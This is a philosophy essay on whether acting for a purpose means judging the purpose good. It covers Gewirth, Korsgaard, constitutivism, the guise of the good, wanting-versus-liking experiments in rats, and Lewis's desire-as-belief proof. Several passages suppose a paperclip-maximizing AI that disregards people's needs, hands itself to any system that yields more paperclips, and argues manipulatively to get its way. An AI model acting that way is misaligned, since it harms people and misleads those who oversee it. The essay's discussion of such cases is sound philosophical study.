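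Gewirth's other option is to say that the man's purpose seems to him "good on some criterion he implicitly accepts insofar as he has that purpose". This claim could never turn out to be false, because the purpose is the only evidence for the criterion. Piper objects that behaviour alone does not settle which judgements we should ascribe to someone. For example, we might watch a woman put herself through law school and conclude that she values certain things, but nothing in her behaviour makes our interpretation the correct one.

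Piper also doubts that acting for a purpose involves valuing it, even though she rejects the Humean theory of motivation. She thinks that a resolution, an inference or another person can give an agent a goal without any desire.

Contempt is the easier case for Gewirth's side. The man who despises the feud is at odds with himself, and we might say that he ought to stop either following it or despising it. That doesn't yet commit him to calling the feud good, but it does suggest that purposes and value judgements should be consistent. Someone who is merely indifferent to his goal has made no value judgement that could conflict with it, and neither has the maximizer.

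Deryck Beyleveld, who wrote a book-length defence of Gewirth, bases the argument on the principle that if an agent needs X to achieve her purpose E, she ought to pursue or defend having X, or else give up E. This principle does not mention goodness. The man with the phone can accept it without approving of anything, since he can see that he has to pay his phone bill or stop following the feud. But he can always satisfy the principle by stopping, so it never follows that he ought to pay. Beyleveld could answer that people need freedom, unlike a phone, for every purpose, so an agent could stop defending her freedom only by giving up all her purposes.

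### How far the commitment would reach

Regan (1999), in *Gewirth on Necessary Goods*, grants that people regard their purposes as good and asks what else this commits them to valuing. He imagines a man called Zeke whose sole purpose is to glorify the god Baal by performing the rituals Baal has commanded. If Baal cares only that certain human bodies make certain movements at certain times, Zeke need not value even the freedom to choose to worship Baal. He would be content for the high priests to move his body through electrodes in his brain. He might even prefer it, since people who choose freely sometimes lack the willpower to do what they have chosen.

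Regan's other example is Joan, who wants to be dead. She has to be alive to act on this purpose, but she need not value being alive, even as a means, because if she were already dead she would have what she wanted. Her case is also a problem for the formal version. If "needing" something for a purpose means needing it in order to act, then Joan needs to be alive but doesn't have to regard her life as good. If it means needing it for the purpose to be fulfilled, then she doesn't need to be alive at all, although under another axiom every agent needs freedom and well-being for every purpose.

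Like Zeke, the maximizer has only one final goal. It would hand over control of itself to any system that it expected to make more paperclips.

This matters for a 2014 proposal by András Kornai, who argued, as Fuenmayor and Benzmüller report, that Gewirth's principle could limit what a highly capable artificial agent does. He assumed that we can represent the principle reliably in a machine, and that the machine can recognise both itself and human beings as agents who act on purposes they have chosen. The machine would then have to respect people's basic rights above all else, or it would contradict itself.

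Whether a paperclip maximizer would contradict itself by ignoring people's needs depends on whether "I do X for purpose E" implies "E is good". The maximizer can accept that it needs freedom of action to make paperclips and that people need freedom to do what they want. Both claims are descriptive, so it can act on the first and ignore people's needs without inconsistency. It would be inconsistent only if it had claimed a right for itself, and it has no reason to do that unless claiming a right would lead to more paperclips.

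Engineers could still build the principle into a machine as a rule. The machine might then respect human rights because of that rule, but Gewirth's argument would give no assurance that a rational agent without the rule would come to accept the principle. Even a machine that accepted every step of the argument might not act on its conclusion, since people often violate principles they sincerely hold.

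### Conferring value by choosing

Gewirth's argument is supposed to apply to any purpose a person freely acts on, while Korsgaard's version applies to choices people make after asking themselves whether something is worth doing. She first drew it from Kant in 1986 and restates it in *Valuing Our Humanity* (2021). She argues that because we are rational, we can't decide to pursue an end unless we take it to be good. But most of our ends are just things we happen to be inclined towards, and these have no value in themselves. We must therefore assume that we have the power to make our ends good by rationally choosing them, and in doing so we attribute value to ourselves.

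A stamp collector may admit that old stamps are only scraps of printed paper. According to Korsgaard, she can still think completing the set is worthwhile because it is important to her, and she thereby treats what is important to her as something that matters. She doesn't have to think the stamps are good beforehand.

Korsgaard now argues that valuing people largely consists in treating the things they care about as mattering. This is her reply to some readers who could not see why the source of all value must itself be valuable. A father who has no interest in dinosaurs but drives across town to find the right plastic one for his daughter shows that he values her. Someone who treats her own interests as mattering only because they are hers likewise shows that she values herself.

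In *Why Must We Treat Humanity with Respect*, Ridge (2005) breaks Korsgaard's argument into premises and attacks the claim that things are good because we rationally choose them. Korsgaard defends this claim mainly by arguing that we would otherwise have to believe in mysterious moral facts. Ridge answers that if calling something good expresses an attitude rather than describing the world, we can say we choose things because they are good without believing in such facts. He also thinks the argument undermines itself, because if things have value only when someone rationally chooses them, it is hard to see how humanity could have the unconditional value the conclusion requires. Korsgaard has since said that we confer value on humanity as well.

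Ridge grants the first premise, that people who make a rational choice judge its object to be good. He thinks this is fairly uncontroversial as long as "good" means "choiceworthy". That is reasonable if people make a rational choice only after stepping back from an impulse and asking whether to act on it. A collector who asks whether the set is worth the trouble, decides that it is, and flies to Lyon has made a judgement of value.

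The maximizer never asks itself that question about paperclips. Korsgaard says that an antelope fleeing a lion knows "to run" but does not know that she has a reason to run. The maximizer is far better than an antelope at working out what to do, but it is no more able to question its final goal. So her argument doesn't commit it to valuing anything. Korsgaard might add that the maximizer doesn't choose its end, which seems correct, but an agent can have a goal it did not choose.

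### Hearts and agents

Smith (2018), in *From Knowledge of Our Existence to Normative Knowledge*, also argues that being an agent brings a standard of goodness with it, but the standard applies to the agent and not to its goals. He uses Judith Jarvis Thomson's idea of a "goodness-fixing kind", a kind whose members we can rank from best to worst if we understand what the kind is. For example, the function of a heart is to supply the body with enough blood, so we can rank hearts by how well they do this.

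We can state this ranking in purely descriptive terms, because a heart's place in it depends only on how well it supplies the body with blood. Smith thinks we can then explain other evaluative and normative words in terms of the ranking. When a doctor wonders why the heart of a patient with cold hands and feet isn't doing what it is supposed to do, "supposed to" refers to what the hearts at the top of the ranking do. Smith concludes that there is no completely general gap between "is" and "ought".

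He then argues that "agent" is a kind of this sort. An agent is anything that can know its world and satisfy its desires there, so better agents know more and are better at getting what they want. They are also better at fitting means to ends. Suppose John wants to get stronger and believes that either lifting weights or swimming would work, though he is more confident about lifting weights. If he were fully rational about means, he would want to do both, but would want to lift weights more. If he became unable to lift weights, he would still want to swim. We can check this without deciding whether it is good for John to be strong.

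By Smith's standard, the maximizer is an excellent agent, because it predicts accurately and switches to another policy as soon as its first choice stops being the best. But it is good only in the sense in which Geach was willing to call someone a good burglar. The standard applies to the maximizer whether or not it accepts any evaluative claim, just as a heart can be defective even though it has no beliefs.

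Smith calls his results quite modest, since they leave open whether agents have reasons to act morally. He believes that an ideal agent would care about recognisably moral ends, but he leaves the argument for another occasion. If he is right, an agent devoted only to paperclips falls short of the ideal. It would still have its goal, possibly without ever having judged that goal good.

### The shmagent

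Constitutivism is the attempt to derive norms from what it takes to be an agent. In *Agency, shmagency*, Enoch (2006) argues that it fails because someone could accept that agents are subject to a standard and still ask why that should matter to him. Enoch imagines a character who is told that nobody counts as an agent without a certain aim. The character replies that he is "perfectly happy being a shmagent", something very like an agent but without that aim.

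This reply uses an analogy with chess. A player who moves her knight diagonally breaks the rules, but the rules give her a reason to stop only if she has a reason to play chess, and they can't provide that reason themselves. Enoch thinks we would likewise need a reason to be agents, and that constitutivism can't explain where that reason would come from.

Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency differs from a game like chess. People can stop a chess game to consider whether to go on playing, but considering whether to go on being an agent is itself something an agent does. Even a man deciding whether to end his life is weighing reasons and, if he goes ahead, choosing means. So if the shmagent is really arguing with us, he is already doing what he says he doesn't care about.

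This is a good reply to the shmagent as a debater, but it is less clear that being unable to stop doing something gives anyone a reason to do it well. A prisoner whose guards force him to play chess all day could still wonder why he should try to win. Ferrero would point out that the prisoner is wondering this from outside the game, whereas nobody can wonder about agency from outside agency. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues instead that the nature of agency could give agents reasons even if nobody had a reason to be an agent. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) also finds the objection overrated, but argues that both sides are wrong about where agency's norm gets its authority.

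Ferrero does not try to show which norms follow from being an agent. So even if the man following the celebrity feud can't escape being an agent, we would need a separate argument that agents have to value their purposes, and his case is a reason to doubt that they do.

Ferrero also does not deny that something could be wholly indifferent to the standards of agency, which on his account include giving reasons and asking for them. He argues that such a thing could not sincerely take part in an argument about those standards. The maximizer might still join the argument if it expected to get more paperclips by persuading us, and it would then offer whatever reasons seemed most likely to work.

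## Whether people and animals want things in which they see no good

Michael Stocker rejected the guise of the good, the view that we desire only what appears good, because he thought it did not fit the way people behave. In "Desiring the Bad" (1979), he called it "clearly and simply false". Yao (2019), in *The Undesirable & the Adesirable*, describes the kind of case he relied on. Someone in a foul or desperate mood may want to destroy something that matters a great deal to himself or to others, and may choose whatever strikes him as a bad thing to do.

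Dejection also makes people stop wanting things they still think good. A man may be too low to want to answer a friend's letter while agreeing that it would be kind to answer. This doesn't contradict the basic form of the guise of the good, which holds that people desire only what seems good to them. A counterexample would have to be someone who wants something in which he sees no good. Orsi explains that only some defenders add the converse, that people desire whatever seems good to them.

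Velleman supplies such a case by extending his example of the man in despair. Besides sitting at home with the shades drawn, the man smashes some crockery. He does it because it seems utterly worthless, not to feel better, which seems to him as ludicrous a project as any other. If smashing crockery seemed good, even just good for someone in despair, he would deliberately avoid it. A defender could say that smashing plates seems good to the man in that it suits his mood. But by his own account, he wouldn't smash them if it seemed good in that way. The defender has to answer that he is wrong about himself, which is possible, though nothing in the story supports it.

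### Satan and the pears

In Milton's *Paradise Lost*, Satan says after his defeat, "Evil be thou my Good". Critics of the guise of the good think he pursues evil because it is evil, and not from weakness of will. Anscombe thought we could ask him what is good about its being bad. He might answer that goodness is impotent, slavish and inglorious, and that he keeps his liberty by rejecting it. He would then be pursuing something he sees as good. Orsi calls this reply to the critics "inclusion". Velleman objects that someone who does evil for liberty and glory is still a lover of the good, and "a rather sappy Satan".

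In the *Confessions*, Augustine recalls stealing some pears with his friends as a boy, and writes that he loved them "only for the theft's sake". He may, then, have wanted to steal without seeing any good in it. The best reply draws on another of his remarks, which Raz quotes, that the theft "pleased us all the more because it was forbidden". If Augustine stole for the pleasure of breaking a rule, he saw some good in stealing. But it is less clear that he stole *for* the pleasure. A climber is pleased to reach the summit because she wanted to get there, but it doesn't follow that she climbed for the pleasure.

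Raz (2016) argues in *The Guise of the Bad* that, so far as people can do something because it is bad, this does not contradict the guise of the good. He distinguishes doing something for the reason that it is bad from being moved by the features that make it bad. A boy might find a theft exciting because it is forbidden. The feature that makes the theft wrong then also moves him, but he need not treat its wrongness as a reason to steal, and he could also think stealing would be fun.

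Whether any case could count against inclusion depends on what its defenders accept as evidence. If Anscombe is right that Satan does evil only to keep his liberty, he should lose interest in evil once he can keep his liberty without it. If he carried on, that would be evidence against her reading. She could then suggest that he wants glory, and we could check that too. But if defenders of inclusion insist that he must see *some* good in evil simply because he pursues it, no evidence could count against their view.

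Widening the thesis makes it harder to refute, but some cases still don't fit. Taliaferro and Knuths (2023) hold in *How Sinful Is Sin?* that people do what appears to them good, or the least bad thing available. This covers someone who breaks a plate because everything else he could do seems worse. Velleman's man, however, is avoiding the good options rather than looking for the least bad one.

### Anger, compulsion and disgusting sights

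People also smash dishes in anger, often without considering whether it is worthwhile. Orsi, drawing on a 1991 paper by Rosalind Hursthouse, describes such actions as done out of an emotion but not in order to express it. A woman who throws a plate at the wall may have no further purpose, yet she throws it intentionally. Raz replies that her anger loosens her control, so she acts less intentionally. He thinks her action differs from an irresistible compulsion partly because she could have chosen to throw the plate as a fitting way to express her rage.

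Raz treats compulsion in a similar way. Rachel, a kleptomaniac, steals a tin of pickled gherkins from a supermarket. Jane, acting on a hypnotist's suggestion, puts on a dress, takes it off and returns it to the wardrobe. Both women know what they are doing and control their movements well enough to succeed, but deny that they saw any reason to do it. Raz believes them and counts both cases as exceptions to his thesis, since neither woman's goal is fully her own. He thinks a theory of action without exceptions would probably have missed something.

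Raz extends this strategy, which Orsi calls exclusion, to Satan. On Raz's account, Satan has deliberately inverted his values and acts because of the non-rational allure of being contrary rather than for a reason. Orsi points out that this allure is hard to separate from what Satan desires. Exclusion may therefore protect Raz's thesis, which is about acting for reasons, but it leaves Satan with a goal in which he sees no good.

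Raz leaves room for counterevidence because he allows exceptions only where the action is also defective as an intentional action. We can look for defects such as hypnosis or loss of control without first deciding whether the agent saw any good in what she did. If she saw no good in it and the action had no such defect, it would count against the thesis.

Raz himself describes something close to this. An accident outside Jamie's window has left people with horrible injuries. Jamie can't help them and knows the sight will disgust him. He could resist the urge to look, but he goes to the window anyway and feels ill. He says he had no reason to look. Raz concedes that this is not a case of diminished intentionality, and suggests that Jamie may have misunderstood what a reason is. If people have reason to satisfy such urges, Jamie had a reason and failed to recognise it.

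That seems doubtful, because Jamie can understand that he has an urge to look at something sickening and still deny that the urge counts in favour of looking. And if denying that one had a reason always shows confusion about reasons, nobody's testimony could count against the thesis. The same would be true of the father who fled the fire.

### Perversity as a marginal case

David Sussman proposed in 2009 that perverse people do act for reasons, but in a way that undermines their ability to act. On Orsi's account, people who reject the whole idea of justifying themselves cut themselves off from the social life that sustains this ability. Satan would then be an unhealthy agent rather than a counterexample to the thesis. Orsi calls this strategy marginalisation.

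We can imagine evidence against the claim that perversity undermines people's agency. Setiya asks whether there could be a thriving community of perverse agents. If its members kept making and carrying out plans for generations, perversity would not be undermining their agency. A single perverse act, such as a boy stealing pears one night, is weaker evidence because it may do no lasting harm to his agency.

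A defender could also say that rational agency requires only a general disposition to care whether one's actions are justified. A woman who usually cares could then smash a plate without seeing any good in it. Only someone who never cared would be evidence against this version, and the defender might deny that such a person was a rational agent. The generic version of the thesis, modelled on "Birds lay eggs", has trouble explaining its exceptions. Orsi notes that a seagull's genes may explain why it lays no eggs, but "rational agent" is an abstract category with no natural conditions that could explain an exception. Marginalisation, like the generic version, allows that a person can sometimes want something without seeing any good in it.

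### The shiny, the huge and the charming

Yao thinks both sides have overlooked some ordinary desires. "Because it's so shiny!" and "Because it's so huge!" are intelligible answers to why someone wants a thing, even if we don't suppose that the speaker thinks shininess or hugeness good. A stamp collector might want the complete set because it is enormous, and think its size neither good nor bad.

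Yao nevertheless agrees with defenders of the guise of the good that some motivations are not desires in the sense that interests them. Smith mentions a man with a lifelong "yen" to drink a can of paint. Learning that he has always had this yen does not help us understand him when he finally drinks some. Nor would we usually say that a woman with a compulsion desires to wash her hands seven times before leaving home. Yao connects this with how we respond to people. We may resent someone's cruel desire or praise a kind one, but we tend to study or treat someone whose motivation we can't understand.

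An action can be puzzling even when the person hasn't lost control. Anscombe imagined someone who hunts out all the green books in his house and spreads them carefully on the roof for no particular reason. He may be able to stop whenever he likes, but we still don't understand why he does it. An artist who can't stop to eat or sleep until she has finished a work has less control, but we understand her and give her credit for what she makes.

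Learning that the man thinks books on roofs are good in themselves would not make his desire intelligible, just as it would not in the case of the saucer of mud. Yao concludes that a purely formal thesis, which requires only that people see their aims as good in some way, cannot separate intelligible desires from unintelligible ones. The good has to be one that a human being could plausibly see in the thing. But Yao thinks natural attraction, rather than goodness, sets the limits on what people can intelligibly want. She calls bad things undesirable and things that hold no attraction for human beings "adesirable". Cruelty can be undesirable without being adesirable, while endlessly counting blades of grass is adesirable but not especially bad.

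Yao uses attraction to charm to answer a possible objection, that a liking for shiny things is a crude appetite, like a taste for sugar, and that the thesis was never about such appetites. Attraction to charm responds to experience and thought, since people can learn to tell a charming talker from a flatterer or from someone who is merely beautiful. Yet they may become better judges of charm without coming any closer to a view about whether charm is good.

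The defender's best reply is that being attracted to charm is the same thing as charm appearing good to you. Yao asks for an argument that everything attractive appears good, and thinks that any such argument would need a substantial theory of human nature or of value. Her demand is fair, because "It's charming, but I see nothing good in that" sounds like something a sensible person could mean. But her category of the naturally attractive needs limits too. If it included everything that anybody wanted, her claim would be as hard to test as the one she rejects.

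### Infants and animals

A baby who grabs a rattle seems to want it, though she can't think it is worth having. Orsi describes several replies. Jennifer Hawkins suggested in 2008 that infants have "evaluative impressions", experiences in which a response such as grabbing feels as though it makes sense. Tenenbaum looks for the right sort of transition from being drawn to several things to settling on one. A dog that hesitates between its dinner and the door might qualify. Raz sets animals aside, because he thinks creatures without concepts act intentionally under radically different conditions.

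Tenenbaum's proposal makes the claim easier to check, since we can watch how a dog settles on one of two things that attract it. But if the door seems good to the dog only in the sense that the dog settles on it, then "the dog sees some good in going out" only redescribes its behaviour. Some experimenters have looked for something further to measure by recording what animals pursue separately from what they enjoy.

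### Salt-deprived rats and a metal lever

Psychologists and neuroscientists who study motivation often put "wanting" and "liking" in quotation marks. "Wanting" is the pull of a reward, or of a signal of one, on behaviour. Researchers measure it by how readily an animal approaches something or works for it. "Liking" is the pleasure of getting the reward. Rats and human infants both lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so researchers can score "liking" from these facial reactions.

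Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 female rats with metal levers that came out of the wall with a sound. Whenever one lever appeared, a tube delivered water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth, and the rats gaped in disgust. Another lever signalled sugar water, and a third signalled nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall, and approached and nibbled the sugar lever.

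The experimenters then gave the rats injections that produced a strong appetite for salt, a state the animals had never been in. The next day they presented the levers without any salt or sugar. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared and within seconds were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it over 1,000 per cent more than on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever didn't change, and they still largely ignored the third lever, so the injections had not simply made them more active.

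The rats tasted the salt again only afterwards. Their "liking" reactions were 40 times as frequent as on any earlier day. Once their sodium levels had recovered, the lever attracted them less. Brain tissue from another 21 rats showed that the combination of the lever and the salt appetite sharply increased Fos, a protein that marks recent activity in neurons, in brain regions involved in motivation. In one part of the nucleus accumbens, it was 1,700 per cent above normal.

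So the rats wanted to reach a lever that had only ever signalled something disgusting, without first learning that salt had become pleasant. The result separates present "wanting" from past "liking" more clearly than from present "liking", because over 80 per cent of the rats also made "liking" faces towards the end of the lever presentations, before they had tasted the salt again.

Defenders of the guise of the good can even welcome the result. Salt was good for these rats by the time they approached the lever. If a desire is a kind of perception of what is good, the rats' desire was accurate, and it arose faster than they could have learned from experience. Evidence of wanting without any appearance of good would require animals that pursued the lever while it still seemed bad to them.

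Earlier experiments that Robinson and Berridge discuss bear a little more closely on judgement. In some of them, salt-hungry rats failed to take actions that would have got them salt until they had tasted it while hungry for it. Robinson and Berridge suggest that those rats relied on memories of how unpleasant the results of such actions had been, whereas a distinctive signal can attract an animal directly. If a remembered value is anything like an opinion, the signal seems to have bypassed it. But the comparison is between different experiments, and remembering a nasty taste is very different from judging what is worth having.

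### Dopamine and addiction

Other experiments separate present "wanting" from present "liking" more directly. Many researchers once thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced pleasure. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, concluded from a review and a new experiment on dopamine loss that dopamine does not. In a later review, *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) describe rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant regions. The rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, but they had normal "liking" reactions when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, have likewise given normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they were apathetic about such rewards.

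These are cases of "liking" without "wanting", so like the man who doesn't answer the letter, they bear on whether people desire whatever seems good. The guise of the good concerns the opposite case, "wanting" without "liking". The evidence for this case is that stimulating the dopamine system makes rats pursue food more eagerly without making them like it more. They presumably still like it somewhat, so pleasure may explain some of their pursuit, but not the extra eagerness.

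Robinson and Berridge apply this to addiction. In their theory, repeated drug use can sensitise the dopamine system of vulnerable people for years, so that signals of the drug provoke increasing "wanting" while "liking" stays the same or declines. Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, stress that the theory covers only compulsive use, and that people also take drugs to fit in or to relieve distress. Researchers disagree about whether the theory covers opioids. In one brain-imaging study, heroin produced euphoria in addicted people without any detectable release of dopamine. Robinson and Berridge reply that such scans are insensitive and that the participants were taking methadone, which could have masked the effect. They also cite scans in which morphine and a related drug did release dopamine.

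*Investigating mood-modification, withdrawal, and sensitization in compulsive sexual behaviour* reports similar evidence for behaviour that doesn't involve drugs. In response to sexual material, people with compulsive sexual behaviour reported more wanting than a comparison group, but no more liking. More explicit material increased both wanting and liking in both groups, so the two were still far from independent.

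In work by Marian Fischman, cocaine users could press either of two buttons, one for a very low dose of cocaine and the other for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless and delivered only salt water, but they pressed the cocaine button more. They seemed to want something they judged worthless. However, they insisted they were choosing the two buttons equally often. They did not know they were favouring cocaine, so a defender of the view that having a goal requires judging it good can deny that they favoured it intentionally.

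An addict who goes out to buy drugs knows what he is doing. The unpublished draft *Liking versus Wanting* argues that he has a goal and not merely a habit, since he can make elaborate plans and will snort the drug if he can't inject it. Its more everyday example is a writer who takes a break to play solitaire, decides that the current game will be his last, and then finds himself playing another. He is bored, expects no enjoyment from winning, and doesn't dread going back to work.

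The draft describes liking as a way of seeing something as good without needing the concept of goodness. If it were the only way of seeing something as good, "wanting" without "liking" would refute the guise of the good. But people can see good in things they don't expect to like. A patient can think a painful operation is worth having while disliking every moment. The addict may also see some good in getting rid of his urge, and the draft allows for this exception.

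### How an experiment could test judgement

To test judgement, experimenters would have to measure it separately from both "wanting" and "liking", in people who knew what they were choosing. Jamie's case suggests a way to do this. Volunteers could press one of two clearly labelled keys, one to see a photograph of an injury and the other to see a blank screen. Before choosing, they would say how pleasant they expected the photograph to be, and whether they saw *any* good in looking at it, such as learning something, satisfying their curiosity or getting rid of an urge. The number of times they were willing to press the key for the photograph would measure their "wanting".

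The experimenters could then strengthen the urge with a signal that had often come before such photographs, and see whether people pressed more without changing their answers about what was good. They could also offer a distraction known to end the urge, which anyone who only wanted relief from it should be happy to take. If people turned it down and kept pressing, while expecting no pleasure and seeing nothing in favor of looking, it would be hard to maintain that they believed looking was in some way good. The experimenters could also check whether people had reported their opinions accurately by asking if they would recommend the photograph to a friend.

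Tenenbaum could still say that the photograph *appeared* good to them. To test this, we would need some sign of the appearance other than the pressing. We have such a sign for the Müller-Lyer lines, because people who know that the lines are equal can still say which looks longer. If volunteers likewise reported that the photograph looked good to them although they knew it was not, that would support Tenenbaum. If they did not, he would have to explain what the appearance is besides their wanting to look.

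## Whether a desire could be a belief about what is good

An experiment of that kind would measure wanting something and judging it good separately, so it assumes that these are different states. Some philosophers have suggested that a desire might be a belief about what is good. If all desires were such beliefs, nobody could have a goal without judging it good, and the experimenters would be measuring the same state twice.

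In 1988, David Lewis used decision theory to argue that desires can't be beliefs about what is good. His paper *Desire as belief* (reprinted in 1999) opens with a case that an opponent of Hume might raise. A philosophy department has to hire either Meane or Neiss. Neiss is your old friend, sensible and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that this would be good, all things considered. A belief seems to have moved you against your desire. Lewis replies that you also desire to hire the best candidate. This desire is "cold", since you feel no enthusiasm, but cold desires can move people too. His opponent can then ask what this cold desire is, if it isn't just the belief that hiring the best candidate would be good.

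### Desire and belief as numbers

Lewis put the opponent's idea into numbers. In the sequel, Lewis's *Desire as belief II* (1996, reprinted in 1999), he reads Hume's remark that reason is the slave of the passions as a claim about degrees, namely that our actions serve our values according to our credences. A credence is a degree of belief from 0 to 1. Let *C* stand for someone's credence in a claim, and *V* for how strongly she desires that the claim be true, on the same scale. Lewis's "Desire-as-Belief" thesis holds that for any claim *A* and any rational person:

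$$V(A) = C(A \text{ is good})$$

According to the thesis, if the stamp collector has a credence of 0.6 that it would be good for a museum to buy her collection, she should desire the purchase to degree 0.6. The thesis is only about rational people. *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2016) points out that if it were about everyone, ordinary experience of our confused desires would be enough to refute it, without a proof.

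Lewis also relied on a rule from Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory. The museum might buy the collection and display it, or buy it and leave it in a basement. The value of the purchase is the average value of these possibilities, each weighted by how likely it is *given* that the museum buys. If the collector values display at 0.9 and the basement at 0.1, and thinks display three times as likely, then:

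$$V(A) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$$

What might happen if the museum doesn't buy has no place in this sum.

### Lewis's refutation

The argument Lewis gave in 1996 is simpler than his original one. It assumes that people learn by Bayesian updating. When the collector learns something, she drops the possibilities that conflict with it and scales up her credences in the others until they add up to 1 again. The argument then runs:

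1. By the thesis, her desire for *A* equals her credence that *A* is good.
2. If she learned that *A* was true, the thesis would still apply, so her desire for *A* would equal her present credence that *A* is good *given* that *A* is true.
3. Learning that *A* is true would not change her desire for *A*, which was already an average over just those possibilities in which *A* is true.
4. So her credence that *A* is good equals her credence that *A* is good given that *A* is true.

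In symbols, where the upright line means "given":

$$C(A \text{ is good}) = C(A \text{ is good} \mid A)$$

Someone's credences may satisfy this equation for a while, but a single piece of news can change that. Suppose the collector divides the possibilities into four cases, according to whether the museum is buying the collection and whether it would be good if it did. A reliable friend at the museum then tells her that at least one of these is true. This rules out only the case in which neither is true, which had a credence of 0.2, so she divides her other credences by 0.8.

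| Case | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| The museum buys, and this is good | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| The museum buys, and this is not good | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| The museum doesn't buy, but it would be good if it did | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| The museum doesn't buy, and it would not be good if it did | 0.2 | 0 |

Before the news, her credence that a purchase would be good is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, and her credence that it would be good given that the museum buys is also 0.6 (0.3 / 0.5). The news raises the first credence to 0.75 but leaves the second at 0.6 (0.375 / 0.625). The thesis requires her desire to equal both. By the averaging rule, her desire should stay at 0.6, because the news only removed a case in which the museum doesn't buy.

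Requiring desire and belief to be only roughly equal doesn't help. If the collector had started out thinking a purchase very unlikely, with credences of 0.03, 0.02, 0.57 and 0.38 in the four cases, the desire and the belief would again both have started at 0.6. The same news would have raised the belief to about 0.97 and left the desire at 0.6.

Lewis assumes that when the collector's credences change, she still values each complete outcome, described in every relevant detail, exactly as much as before. He also assumes that "It would be good for the museum to buy the collection" is true in the same possible situations as before, and that her credences in the remaining cases keep their proportions. The thesis has to hold both before and after the news. It could still hold if she had given no credence to some of the four cases from the start, but then it would apply only to people who had already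 made up their minds on certain points. Arló Costa, Collins and Levi (1995) reached a similar negative result in *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference*.

### Desire as expected goodness

In the example, the collector's desire keeps pace with her credence that a purchase would be good given that the museum makes one. Huw Price proposed in 1989 that desire should equal this conditional credence, and Lewis's proof doesn't refute that proposal. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, offered a related thesis, on which the strength of a rational person's desire for something matches its expected goodness. Let *G*ᵢ be the claim that the world is good to degree *i*. Then:

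$$V(A) = \sum_i i \times C(G_i \mid A)$$

If the collector thinks that, given a purchase, the world is equally likely to be good to degree 8 or degree 2, she should desire the purchase to degree 5.

Broome's version allows for degrees of goodness, and Bradley and Stefánsson show why any such thesis must. In their example, you are out sailing when two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard. You are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, and you find saving both about twice as desirable as saving her alone. According to Desire-as-Belief, you would have to be about twice as confident that saving both would be good, but no credence can be higher than 1. By the same reasoning, if six friends fell in, your credence that saving any one of them would be good could be at most one in six. Broome can say that you are almost certain that each rescue would be good, and that saving more people is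 good to a higher degree.

This example is a more persuasive objection to the simple thesis than Lewis's proof, because it doesn't depend on any theory of learning. But it is a weaker objection to the general idea, because a defender can answer it by adding degrees of goodness. Lewis thought he could extend his proof to cover degrees.

Broome thought that Hume's followers and their opponents could both accept his thesis, but would disagree about whether people's desires ultimately determine how good a world is. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, agrees that Broome's version is consistent, but notes that it links motivation only to beliefs about how good complete outcomes are. We might have wanted a direct link between being motivated to give money to charity and believing that giving it would be good.

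Lewis had a different complaint about Price's proposal, which Campbell (2017) reconstructs in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*. Lewis thought the proposal amounted to claiming that all rational people measure outcomes by one objective good. Two rational people who started with the same credences and had the same evidence could then never want different things. Lewis called this "a form of anti-Humeanism, sure enough, but not the right form", and did not try to refute it. If this view were true, the paperclip maximizer would have to be irrational or mistaken about something, unless paperclips were the objective good.

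In *A triviality result for the “Desire by Necessity” thesis*, Nissan-Rozen (2015) later proved that Broome's thesis and three other reasonable conditions can hold together only in trivial cases. A defender of the thesis therefore has to give up at least one of the other three.

### What people can learn, and whether it changes what they want

Other philosophers defend something closer to the original thesis by questioning what Lewis assumed about learning. Williams doubts that every claim is something a rational person could learn by itself. We may be unable to receive purely factual information without changing some of our views about what is good. In the example, the collector would learn that one of two things is true and that her friend had said so, and she might infer something from his remark about what the museum would do with her stamps.

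Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, distinguish factual claims from evaluative ones. They describe each possible world by a pair of states, one for all the physical facts and one for all the facts about value. If someone's credence in each pair is her credence in the factual state multiplied by her credence in the evaluative state, learning a purely factual claim never changes her credence in a purely evaluative one. The collector's original credences have this form. Her credence is 0.5 that the museum will buy and 0.6 that a purchase would be good, and 0.5 × 0.6 gives the 0.3 in the first case. If she learned only that the museum was buying, both figures that Lewis compares would stay at 0.6. Her friend's remark causes trouble because it mixes fact and value.

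Bradley and List accept that people sometimes learn mixed claims of this kind. But they see no reason why learning *A* must leave someone's desire for *A* unchanged once her beliefs about what will happen are connected with her beliefs about what is good. In their example, a decathlete who is good at the high jump but slow over 100 metres may prefer a scoring system that rewards jumping, then reverse that preference on learning that she will run well. They conclude that Lewis's argument is valid only when one of its premises is implausible.

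Bradley and Stefánsson reject that premise, which they call Invariance. In Jeffrey's theory, desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be, and news a person already has is worth nothing to her. Suppose a man thinks he is equally likely to survive an operation or not. If news of survival scores 10 and news of death −10, the average weighted by probability is 0. When his chance of survival rises to 0.9, news of survival is less exciting and news of death more of a shock, so the scores become 2 and −18. The weighted average is still 0, and survival still scores 20 more than death. Once he is certain he will survive, news of survival scores 0. Bradley and Stefánsson compare this with Socrates' remark in Plato's *Symposium* that people desire what they don't already have.

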